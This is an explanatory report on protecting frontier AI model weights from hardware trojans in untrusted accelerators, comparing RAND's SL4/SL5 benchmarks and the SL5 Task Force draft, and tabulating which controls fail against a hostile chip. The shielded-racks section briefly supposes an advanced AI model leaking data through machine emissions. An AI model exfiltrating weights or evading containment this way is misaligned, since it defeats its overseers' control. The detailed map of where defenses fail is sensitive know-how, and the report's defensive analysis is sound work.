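# Defending frontier model weights against untrusted chips at the highest security levels

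## What does it mean not to trust the chips?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, therefore guard the weights closely, and security researchers have tried to work out how to protect them from the strongest states. The weights of a large model pass through thousands of chips made and shipped by outside firms, and a state with enough reach could tamper with some of those chips before delivery. Chips are called untrusted silicon when a defender assumes they may contain hidden malicious functions, even with no evidence against any particular chip.

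*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that theft is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and enough computing power to run it, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The prices date from 2024, but the argument depends only on the large gap between them.

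### The chips that handle the weights

The weights are stored as a set of very large files. RAND cites an estimate in the terabytes for GPT-4. A developer can encrypt the files so that only a holder of the key can read them, but protecting the weights becomes difficult when somebody wants to run the model.

A server's host processor, an ordinary CPU, fetches the files and passes them to the accelerators, the GPUs or Google TPUs that do the arithmetic. Each accelerator keeps its share of the weights in memory chips mounted beside it, often from another manufacturer. A frontier model is too big for one accelerator, so engineers spread it over many, and chip-to-chip links and network chips carry intermediate results between them. During training, they also carry the updates that produce the new weights. The server board also has a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators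 use to switch the machine on, monitor its temperature and load new firmware, the low-level software built into a device. The controller doesn't need the weights, but it often controls parts that handle them.

Encryption can protect the weights along most of this route, but not at its end. An accelerator multiplies weights by input numbers and adds up the products, an enormous number of times. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, the chip has to produce 2. If the 0.5 is encrypted, it becomes random-looking bits, and multiplying those by 4 gives a useless answer. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size, so some circuit must hold the unencrypted weights.

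*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data-center operators. In its design, data reach the accelerator encrypted, only the accelerator decrypts them, and it encrypts its output before the host can read anything. If this works as intended, the host processor, the network chips and the management controller handle only encrypted data. That leaves the accelerator and its memory, where, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation.

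### What a hostile chip could do

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry that somebody makes during design, fabrication or packaging. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, who reviewed the literature for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, name three effects: the chip leaks sensitive information, it does something other than what its designers specified, or it denies service. (To call such a chip hostile is shorthand, since the hostility belongs to whoever altered it.)

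In an AI cluster, a leak could expose the weights themselves or the keys that protect them. A key is far smaller than the weights, typically 32 bytes, and an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to read it. A chip that corrupts results could spoil a training run through slightly wrong arithmetic, and the developer's engineers might spend months looking for the fault in their own code. A chip that stops working could reduce the cluster's capacity at a time the attacker chooses.

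Published security goals differ in how many of these effects they cover. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, not integrity or availability. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, also lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A cluster could therefore meet the RAND report's goal and still have no defense against a chip that silently miscalculates.

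The textbook chapter *Hardware Trojans* lists the outside vendor of a ready-made design block, a rogue employee and a rogue factory as parties that could insert a trojan. According to IEEE's overview *Hardware security*, the typical trojan is a small circuit that stays dormant until a rare condition triggers it. A chip that carries one can therefore pass ordinary tests.

How often states do this is much harder to establish. The roughly 30 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, though they largely agreed about ordinary hacking. Many of the national security specialists among them also said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger.

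### Who could do it

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. For each, it defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against an operation of that size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions.

| Attacker category | Rough size of the operation | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
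|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
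| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state infrastructure | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Thiergart and colleagues take RAND's top category of attacker, OC5, as their main adversary. An OC5 operation has the equivalent of about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. They can also draw on access that a state has built up over decades. OC5 has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of OC4. By RAND's definitions, the leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while only a handful of operations reach OC5.

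Chip tampering is mainly a threat from the more capable attackers in the table. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged hardware supply-chain compromise substantially harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the physical access, the relationships with manufacturers or the ability to sustain a long operation. The budget column may overstate the obstacle for states. RAND points out that states develop capabilities once and use them many times, so one more operation can cost far less than building the capability did. A foothold inside a chip supplier seems to be a reusable capability of this kind.

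The higher security levels are defined more tentatively. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading cyber powers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the SL5 Task Force wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's experts disagreed about what the top two levels require, in hardware or anything else. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

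### Two strategies and a test

A defender can respond to untrusted chips in two ways. Supply-chain assurance lowers the chance that a chip is compromised, through supplier vetting, inspection and trusted factories. Architectural containment limits what a compromised chip can leak, corrupt or stop if one gets in. For instance, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities that rely on strict partitions and on data diodes, which physically let data flow in only one direction.

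Scale is the main difficulty for assurance. If vetting left each accelerator with only a one in 100,000 chance of being bad, independently of the others, a cluster of 100,000 would still have about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one bad chip. This figure is only an illustration, because real attackers do not strike at random. One accelerator holds only a share of a large model's weights, but a single bad one may be enough to corrupt a calculation that depends on all the accelerators.

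Every control can be tested the same way, by supposing that a given chip does whatever the attacker wants and checking whether the control still holds. A control's trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for it to hold. The control fails the test if that set includes the hostile chip.

Whether a control works can depend on which chip is hostile and what harm it tries to cause. For example, when accelerators encrypt the traffic between them, a hostile network chip in the middle learns nothing useful from the contents, but it can still drop the traffic and stop the work. The encryption doesn't protect the data from a hostile accelerator, which must decrypt the data to use it.

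A separate device at the edge of the network does not depend on the accelerator behaving correctly, provided that nobody has tampered with that device too. Read literally, two warnings in the literature would rule out this kind of containment. Beaumont and colleagues warn that a trojan may defeat "any and all security mechanisms", and Thiergart and colleagues write that backdoors from the manufacturing stage bypass every other security mechanism. Yet Thiergart and colleagues also require a hardware limit on the data that can leave a weight enclave, the isolated subnetwork that holds the weights, and they expect it to work when other defenses fail. These positions are consistent if the warnings cover only mechanisms that the altered chip itself carries out, such as its own memory isolation or its signed statements about the code it runs.

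### X-rays and air gaps

X-ray inspection on delivery is a clear example of assurance. Thiergart and colleagues want organizations to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods that include radiography. An X-ray can reveal an extra component or a swapped part, but a trojan of a few logic gates in an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors is far harder to detect.

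Inspecting only a sample weakens the check further. If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 are bad and inspectors examine 500 at random, they will miss all ten about 60 percent of the time, even with a perfect instrument. If the instrument detects only half of the bad chips examined, the figure rises to about 78 percent. If an attacker alters every chip of a given design, any sample of that design will include altered chips, but the alteration may still be too small for the instrument to detect.

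Inspecting chips, for example by X-ray, makes it harder for an attacker to get a hostile one into the cluster, and so lowers the probability that one is there. It does not limit what a hostile chip can leak, corrupt or stop once it is running. A repeat inspection helps only if it finds what the earlier one missed.

An air gap, by contrast, still works if the accelerators are hostile, because it does not depend on them. It physically separates a network from the outside world, and Thiergart and colleagues prohibit any external connection to the network where model development and training take place. A hostile accelerator inside could read every weight in its memory but would have no connection for sending them out.

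An air gap protects only against leaks over the network. RAND's catalog of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks, side channels such as electromagnetic emissions from equipment, and recruited insiders, who might carry data out by hand. An air gap also doesn't prevent the other two effects, because a chip can corrupt a training run or shut down without sending any data out. The Iranian nuclear program, which RAND lists among the well-defended targets that attackers breached, shows that sabotage does not need a live connection. By most accounts, the Stuxnet malware reached the centrifuge plant at Natanz on removable drives, then drove the machines outside their safe range while operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet was software and needed no altered chip, whereas a trojan built into a chip would already be inside the facility on the day of delivery.

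A company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot air-gap the machines that serve it, so RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts production use from complete network isolation.

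## What do RAND's two highest security levels ask of hardware?

In its 2024 report, RAND gives each security level a benchmark, the minimum set of measures it estimates a system needs to reach that level's goal. Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below. The report introduced SL4 and SL5. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds on it, as do Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the five levels from weights to research ideas. RAND offers the benchmarks as rough calibration, not as a standard, and expects to correct them over time.

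Sixteen measures in the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks bear directly on chips or the equipment around them. Ten are containment measures and six are assurance measures, though RAND does not use these labels. The last column of the table assumes that an accelerator does whatever the attacker wants.

| Measure | Level | Strategy | If an accelerator is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights kept only in setups physically separate from the outside world | SL4 | Containment | Still holds |
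| Hardware cap on total output | SL4 | Containment | Still holds |
| Simple special-purpose chips at every outside connection | SL4 | Containment | Still holds |
| Monitoring logs that hardware protects from editing | SL4 | Containment | Still holds |
| Speakers, Wi-Fi parts and spare ports removed | SL4, stricter at SL5 | Containment | Holds in part |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Containment | Fails |
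| Completely isolated network | SL5 | Containment | Still holds |
| Tamper-resistant module that never releases the weights | SL5 | Containment | Fails if the module relies on that accelerator |
| Noise and delays added to outside connections | SL5 | Containment | Still holds |
| Computing time that does not depend on the weights | SL5 | Containment | Fails |
| Source-code audit of all hardware | SL4 | Assurance | Has already failed |
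| Automatic check of each device before it joins the network | SL4 | Assurance | Unlikely to catch it |
| Continuous search for signs of intrusion | SL4 | Assurance | Unlikely to catch it |
| Short list of trusted hardware suppliers | SL5 | Assurance | Has already failed |
| Mathematical proof that key components are correct | SL5 | Assurance | Covers the design, not the finished chip |
| Frequent inspection of devices, for example weekly | SL5 | Assurance | Unlikely to catch it |

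### Limits at the edge of the cluster

At SL4 and SL5, RAND wants dedicated hardware, rather than software or general-purpose hardware, to enforce the critical security guarantees, even if developers have to change how they set up data centers. The weights sit in a protected setup, which can be anything from one machine to a whole data center. The rules apply to everything that crosses its boundary, including traffic to the developer's own offices. RAND suspected in 2024 that a standard cloud service could not meet these requirements, though a more specialized one might.

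The output cap covers all continuous connections added together. RAND suggests a yearly ceiling of about 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model, and says a more accurate figure needs further research. One way to enforce the cap is to use cables with limited bandwidth, which a hostile accelerator could not reprogram.

Every outside connection must also pass through a chip that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests, such as running the model on some text. RAND suggests field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, or chips built for this one task. The accelerator then has no direct route to the outside. The interface chip becomes part of the trusted computing base instead, so a trojan in it could open such a route.

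The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about the output cap. Some said it was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm it. The dispute matters here because a cap at the boundary is one of the few measures that keep working when the accelerator itself can't be trusted.

Removing speakers, antennas and spare ports does not fully contain a chip, because it can sometimes transmit without them. RAND cites research in which a computer's memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, emitted a usable Wi-Fi signal. Many experts think such channels are too slow to leak a whole set of weights, but an encryption key is small enough to get out. SL4 calls for protection against only the simplest attempts to read a machine's emissions, for instance by keeping untrusted devices out of the room. SL5 calls for the same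 protection the US government requires for its Top Secret compartmented information.

SL4 also calls for developers to test the boundary. They place software inside the setup that tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet, and a separate team looks for ways out by hand. Many classified government networks run similar automated tests, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. A trojan could stay dormant until one of these lapses gives it a connection.

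### Audits and trusted suppliers

The most ambitious assurance measure at SL4 is a source-code audit of all hardware, after which each device must be validated as secure. In 2024, RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". RAND doesn't define source code for a chip, which could mean the firmware or the files that describe the circuits. Auditing either would check only what the designer wrote, so it would miss a circuit that the factory added later.

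The other two assurance measures at SL4 are automatic checks on devices before they join the network and commercial services that look for traces of hackers. Both are aimed at ordinary intrusions and would struggle to detect a small malicious circuit that has done nothing yet.

SL4 adds no rule about who makes the chips. Its supply-chain entries cover only software, requiring a strict list of permitted applications and a specification for tracking how each program was built. SL4 inherits a fairly loose supplier rule from SL3, under which developers should buy servers and other equipment from reputable, independent companies and avoid any that have faced allegations of espionage.

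SL5 is considerably stricter, requiring developers to either develop hardware internally or buy it from suppliers that highly reliable sources continuously vet and recommend. RAND gives the example of the national security community providing a short list of trusted suppliers. A company that designs its own accelerator still has to send the design to an outside factory, unless it owns one. A short list also concentrates risk, since an attacker who gets inside one trusted supplier can reach every developer that buys from it.

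Formal verification, another SL5 addition, uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. RAND asks for it on components critical to weight security, such as the interface chips at the boundary. It is a good way to rule out design mistakes, and it can reveal a trojan in the design itself if the specification is complete enough, but it doesn't cover circuits that a factory adds afterward.

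At SL5, RAND wants staff to inspect every device on the isolated network frequently, for example weekly, for drill holes, listening devices and replaced cables. These are signs of tampering after installation, and an accelerator that arrived with a trojan inside would show none of them.

### Two ways to isolate the weights

SL5 lets a developer isolate each copy of the weights in one of two ways. The first keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, and RAND expects developers to use it for training and at least part of their research. Information rarely leaves this network, and several people must review and approve each transfer. The storage device that carries the information must have a capacity of at most 1% of the size of the full weights. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month across all routes.

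For most models, that monthly figure is looser than the SL4 cap. Fifty gigabytes a month is 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model, and the two limits match only for a 12-terabyte model. The SL4 cap, which still applies at SL5, limits continuous output such as network traffic, while the SL5 figure also covers disks and documents that people carry out after review. A hostile accelerator would therefore have to hide stolen data in files that reviewers approve.

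The other option is for machines that serve users. It is modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and uses it without revealing it. The certificate authorities that vouch for websites keep their most important keys in such devices. RAND wants a version for AI that holds the weights themselves, runs the model, allows limited further training and has no function for outputting the weights.

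Further training needs limits because its settings can leak information. For example, an engineer who can freely choose the loss function, the formula that measures a model's error, could use the outputs to reconstruct the weights. RAND wants hardware to enforce these limits so that they don't depend on approved software alone. The device also needs a tamperproof enclosure. RAND cites "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3 for this, but the standard has only four levels, so the intended strength is unclear.

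RAND considered this approach far more robust than its other options because nobody could reach the weights except through a few fixed interactions. But it knew of no existing implementation. The open questions included how devices would keep weights synchronized during training and how a company could quickly copy weights to new devices when demand rose.

The module also changes the role of confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data from the host machine's software and operators during processing. At SL4, RAND wants developers to use confidential computing when it is available. The accelerator's protected area creates and keeps the encryption key, and runs only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights and outputs only the model's response. RAND also says the protected area must resist physical attacks, and that GPU versions did not yet do so. Experts overwhelmingly agreed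 that confidential computing was important, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. At SL5, the weights always stay inside the protected area, and hardware limits what the area can do.

Enforcing the limits in hardware gives strong protection against hackers and dishonest employees, since neither can change a circuit with a software update. It also makes the system depend more heavily on the chips that enforce the limits. If one of those chips carries a trojan, the altered circuit may let the weights out.

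The two options therefore differ most when an accelerator is hostile. The air gap still limits the accelerator during training, but on the machines that serve users, a developer would have to fall back on the SL4 measures around the module, mainly the output cap and the interface chips.

### Does RAND assume that an accelerator could be malicious?

RAND lists hostile accelerators as a threat but never works through a design that assumes the accelerators are hostile. Its catalog of attacks includes GPUs and other machine-learning hardware among the equipment that a supply-chain attacker could target. A separate entry covers deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, including "compromising GPU hardware", but all three of its examples involve software: a malicious package that reached test versions of the PyTorch library, shared Google Colab notebooks that ran malicious code,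 and attacks through the Ray framework.

None of RAND's examples of supply-chain attacks is an AI accelerator that somebody altered before delivery, but some involve other hardware. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in the cipher machines it sold, which exposed the secrets of dozens of countries over decades. The buyers had chosen a specialist supplier from a neutral country, which shows the risk of relying on lists of trusted suppliers. RAND also cites allegations that Chinese attacks on computer hardware gave access to the servers of leading US companies and government suppliers.

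RAND listed an attack if it had evidence of real use, if most experts who commented judged the attack new but likely, or if several experts testified about cases that never became public. The entry on machine-learning supply chains therefore shows that experts took the threat seriously, but it doesn't establish that anybody has built a hostile GPU.

RAND's rule on independent security layers comes closest to assuming that hardware is hostile. It asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system's security as having failed.

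Applied strictly, the rule would also cover compromised accelerators. Confidential computing and constant computing time could not count as two layers if both ran on the same accelerator, because one trojan could defeat both. An output cap enforced by separate equipment could count as another layer. But RAND doesn't say which measures make up the four or eight layers, and it justifies the layers mainly by how many zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) a state can use. A developer could therefore plausibly claim eight layers that all assume the accelerators are not compromised.

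### How feasible the attacks are

RAND scored each of its 38 types of attack from 1 to 5 for every attacker category. A 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. Deliberate backdoors in the systems that control access score 2, a 20 to 40 percent chance, for the two strongest categories, OC4 and OC5, and 1 for the three weaker ones.

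RAND says these backdoors overlap heavily with supply-chain attacks. The category includes weakened encryption standards and the Crypto AG machines, so the score is only a rough guide to how likely an accelerator is to contain a trojan. RAND considers backdooring popular infrastructure extremely difficult for anyone without influence over standards or technology, and challenging but possible for a few states and some large technology companies.

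States have easier ways to steal weights than compromising chips. Bribing or otherwise persuading an employee scores 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, and getting an agent hired scores 3 and 5. A state would probably try to use an insider before attacking the chips, unless the developer had already made insider attacks very hard. Developers are supposed to do this at SL4 and SL5, which would make supply-chain attacks relatively more attractive.

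The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 security, except where the attack is specifically a way around a stronger defense, so they do not measure how well SL4 or SL5 would resist attack. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if the attacker needs further steps to get them. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk, so a 2 could mean that a state is able to plant a backdoor but would rather save it for another target.

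Repeated attempts also raise the odds. If each operation has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, at least one of three independent operations succeeds 49 to 78 percent of the time.

RAND based the scores on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were security or other senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six came from national security agencies, six came from the wider information security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND lists no group of chip designers or manufacturing specialists, although some interviewees may have known about those fields.

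The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on drafts, and then debated the scores in in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, the published scores are rounded judgments of where opinion centered, not the output of a formula. RAND discarded an estimate only if existing evidence directly contradicted it, for example if an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

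RAND also used the scores to help assign defenses to security levels. It generally placed each defense at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with experts. The cutoff corresponds to a 20 percent chance that one operation succeeds, which is a high threshold for a secret that an attacker needs to steal only once.

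### Corruption and shutdown

Because RAND set out only to prevent theft, no measure in the table is meant to catch a chip that ruins a training run or stops on command. Some measures could still help. For example, from SL3 upward, developers regularly compare their security software with a protected master copy, and RAND notes that they could extend this to protect the system's integrity more broadly. The comparison would reveal altered software but not a chip that miscalculates while running the correct software.

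Corruption and shutdown can also be steps toward theft. If a developer uses a model to spot malicious network traffic, an attacker who corrupts the model's answers can get stolen data past it. RAND also warns that attackers may disrupt an important service, hoping that hurried engineers will connect a debugging device to an isolated network. A hostile accelerator could cause such a disruption by shutting down at the right moment.

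SL5 sets a strict rule that security comes before availability. Staff may not connect outside devices to the isolated network to fix a critical problem, even while the system is down. The rule removes one path to the weights, but it also makes sabotage more effective, because the developer will take longer to recover when a chip stops working.

### Compartmentalized supply chains

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published security levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind better AI systems, mainly against theft and leaks. Level 3 adds supply-chain assurance, and levels 4 and 5 could require "compartmentalized supply chains", isolated facilities and intensive staff vetting.

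Compartmentalization is the central principle of the 2026 levels. An organization limits where complete insights are kept and who knows them, so that a single compromise reveals less. Applied to a supply chain, it mainly provides containment, since each supplier could give away only the part it handles. It could also provide assurance, because a distributor that doesn't know which order is for a frontier developer would have trouble choosing which chips to alter.

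Neither effect restrains a hostile accelerator once it is running, because the chip still processes whatever the developer gives it. The main benefit is protection against suppliers that leak what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list supply-chain verification, which is plain assurance, among the preparations organizations should plan early because they take years. They say some measures at the top two levels might need government help.

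The 2026 levels leave the 2024 hardware measures in place. An organization that wants to protect its insights must also meet an appropriate level for its weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The two levels can differ, so a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2.

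## What does the draft SL5 standard require of AI chips?

RAND's SL5 benchmark describes what a developer should achieve but leaves most of the engineering unspecified. The SL5 Task Force is trying to specify it. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's first draft standard, version 0.1, which covers accelerators in far more detail than RAND did.

### The Task Force and its draft

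The Task Force began work in March 2025. To meet its target of 2028 or 2029, it wants developers to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In *Security*, a talk from that May, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most developers were between SL2 and SL3.

A small core team leads a technical group of about 100 people, and an executive group that includes chip providers advises on direction. The SL5 Task Force's undated web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists only about 50 participants across both groups, probably because it is older.

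The draft's acknowledgments name Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security executive; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The list, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as unfinished, includes nobody from Nvidia or AMD, although companies like these would have to build the chips the draft describes.

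The draft is a set of additions to SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many high-security organizations already follow the catalog, so they can see what SL5 would add. Each control has a code, such as SR-10 for component inspection, where SR stands for supply chain risk management. Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of the blanks that the catalog leaves for each organization to complete, and they add guidance for AI.

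The draft SL5 standard covers only requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware purchases and specialist staff, because a developer that waits until it needs SL5 to start on these will be too late. Later versions are supposed to build on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

No version later than 0.1 seems to be public. In *About*, part of a web copy of the standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report an update on June 4, 2026 but keep the version number 0.1. The copy has 43 controls in 10 families, the same as in March, and its overview of chip security appears unchanged.

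The next version of the standard is still to come, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated recruiting page from the research training program MATS. The page also describes the team's plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier developers.

### Networks inside networks

The draft is written mainly for developers whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so the draft's air-gapped network, the SL5 Network, is only for development, training and internal use. It can span several sites, including offices, through encrypted links. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could still run models for users at all under SL5.

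Weight enclaves sit inside this network. They hold the weights of "covered models", which the developer considers capable enough to need SL5 protection, and every system that works on the weights directly, including the machines that train the models, run them and study their internal workings. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. If a transfer exceeds the enclave's outbound bandwidth cap, staff must carry the data on encrypted physical media.

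Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Researchers can't write and run code there interactively, and experiments devised by AI models run in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network. This rule also makes a planted trojan harder to activate, because it removes an easy way to send the trigger. A trojan could still activate after a set number of hours of operation or when a rare pattern appears in the training data. The draft requires developers to screen outside data before it enters, but the screening is for material meant to mislead AI models, and a trigger meant for a circuit could look like ordinary text.

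### The controls against a hostile accelerator

The table assumes that an accelerator in a weight enclave does whatever the attacker wants and that all other equipment is uncompromised. Any control that should have kept the chip out has therefore "already failed", although it may have made the attack less likely.

| Control | What it requires | If an accelerator is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| SA-4, purchase contracts | Security features that the vendor must build into the accelerator | No help, since a hostile chip can have them all |
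| SA-20, custom development | In-house or custom versions of critical parts where supply-chain risk is unacceptable | Has already failed |
| SA-21, developer screening | Vetting of outside staff who work on critical hardware | Has already failed |
| SR-3(1), diverse suppliers | Several sources for critical parts, where feasible | Helps only if the other suppliers' chips are clean |
| SR-5(2), tests before acceptance | A check of security features on a sample of accelerators | Unlikely to catch it |
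| SR-9, tamper protection | Accelerators that detect physical tampering and may erase their data | Fails |
| SR-9(1), anti-tamper work at the vendor | Protection during design, manufacturing and integration | Has already failed |
| SR-10, inspection | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and later | Unlikely to catch a small change |
| SR-11, authenticity | Checks for counterfeits and lists of approved manufacturers | Has already failed |
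| IA-3, attestation | Accelerators that prove their identity and firmware to each other | Fails |
| SC-28(3), key storage | A protected store for keys on the accelerator | Fails |
| SC-49, memory isolation | Accelerators that keep the host out of their memory | Fails |
| SI-7(9), (10) and (15), code checks | Accelerators that accept only signed firmware and programs | Fails |
| SC-8(1), links between accelerators | Encryption of all traffic on chip-to-chip links | Fails, because the chip holds the keys |
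| SC-7, network boundary | No outside connection to the SL5 Network | Still holds |
| SC-7(21), enclave isolation | Separate subnetworks for the weights | Still holds |
| SC-7(10), outbound bandwidth cap | A hardware limit on the data that leaves an enclave | Still holds |
| SC-8(1) and SC-29, links between sites | Two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers | Still holds |
| SA-4, shielded racks | Metal enclosures that block radio emissions | Still holds |

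The five controls that still hold all use equipment separate from the accelerator, and all deal with leaks. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect integrity and availability, but almost nothing in the table would stop a hostile accelerator from spoiling a training run or shutting down. The code checks establish that an accelerator is running the approved program, but a chip could pass them and still multiply incorrectly.

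Shielded racks are a control that doesn't depend on the chip. The draft requires enclosures that weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, letting through one ten-billionth of the power. Thiergart and colleagues want them partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying a machine's emissions. A trojan could do the same, and the shielding would block its signals too.

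An accelerator in a shielded rack could still leak data by varying how much electricity it uses, because somebody with access to the power supply might read the pattern. The draft addresses this with dedicated power conditioning, which smooths out such patterns before they reach the outside.

### What the vendor has to build in

The most ambitious demands on chips are in SA-4, the control on purchase contracts. A developer's contract should require the accelerator to have its own protected identity and keys, block the host from its memory, encrypt its links, refuse unapproved code and resist physical tampering. The vendor has to design these features in before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to approach vendors while the chip's basic architecture is still under discussion.

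The draft describes three situations in which the accelerator's security features should keep the weights safe: an attacker controls the host machine, intercepts traffic between chips, or physically attacks the hardware. None of these covers an accelerator that arrives with a trojan. The draft's general list of threats includes supply-chain compromise, but the accelerator features can't protect against it because they rely on the accelerator itself to carry them out.

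They also make the manufacturer a larger part of the trusted computing base. Each accelerator would carry an identity key from the factory, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as unforgeable, and would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. An attacker inside the company that programs the keys might not need a trojan. With a copy of one accelerator's identity key, the attacker could build a device that passes for that accelerator, and other accelerators would then send it data as if it were genuine. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can produce firmware that every chip accepts.

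The features are still worth the money, because hacking a host is much easier than altering a chip, and existing accelerators don't yet fully protect data from the host. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends partly on a protected area in the host's processor.

If no vendor's product is acceptable, SA-20 calls for custom development. Its short guidance refers developers to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk, and advises them to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so they can maintain what they have made. These are mostly software practices, and they don't help much with a chip that somebody else manufactures.

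Ten of the draft's 14 controls on purchasing and supply chains tell developers to apply SP 800-161, in some cases with a few added details. The other four, on purchase contracts, sample tests, tamper protection and anti-tamper work at the vendor, have guidance written specifically for accelerators. One of the general controls still extends security requirements to a supplier's own suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth tier, which could include makers of memory chips. Another applies the AI company's five tiers of staff vetting to outside developers. A state that has spent decades building access to a chip supplier might well have recruited people who would pass such vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies have limited ability to vet people.

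### What a sample test can find

SR-5(2) requires developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how large the sample should be.

Suppose that 1 percent of the chips in a very large delivery are bad, that inspectors pick chips at random, and that their test exposes every bad chip it is used on. Each chip they pick has a 99 percent chance of being good, so the chance that 300 chips are all good is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Testing 300 chips therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. In general, if a share p of the chips is bad, testing n of them finds at least one bad chip with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

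Sampling quickly becomes less effective as bad chips become rarer. If one chip in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 300 has only about a 26 percent chance of finding one, and inspectors need to test about 3,000 to get back to 95 percent. If a delivery of 100,000 contains a single bad chip, they need to test 95,000 for the same chance. An attacker who wants a key or a small share of the weights may need far fewer than 1,000 altered chips, which would be one percent of that delivery.

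If the attacker changed the chip's master design, every chip has the trojan (p = 1), so any sample will include it. But testing more chips doesn't help, because they all contain the same circuit. If the first chip passes, the other 299 almost certainly will too.

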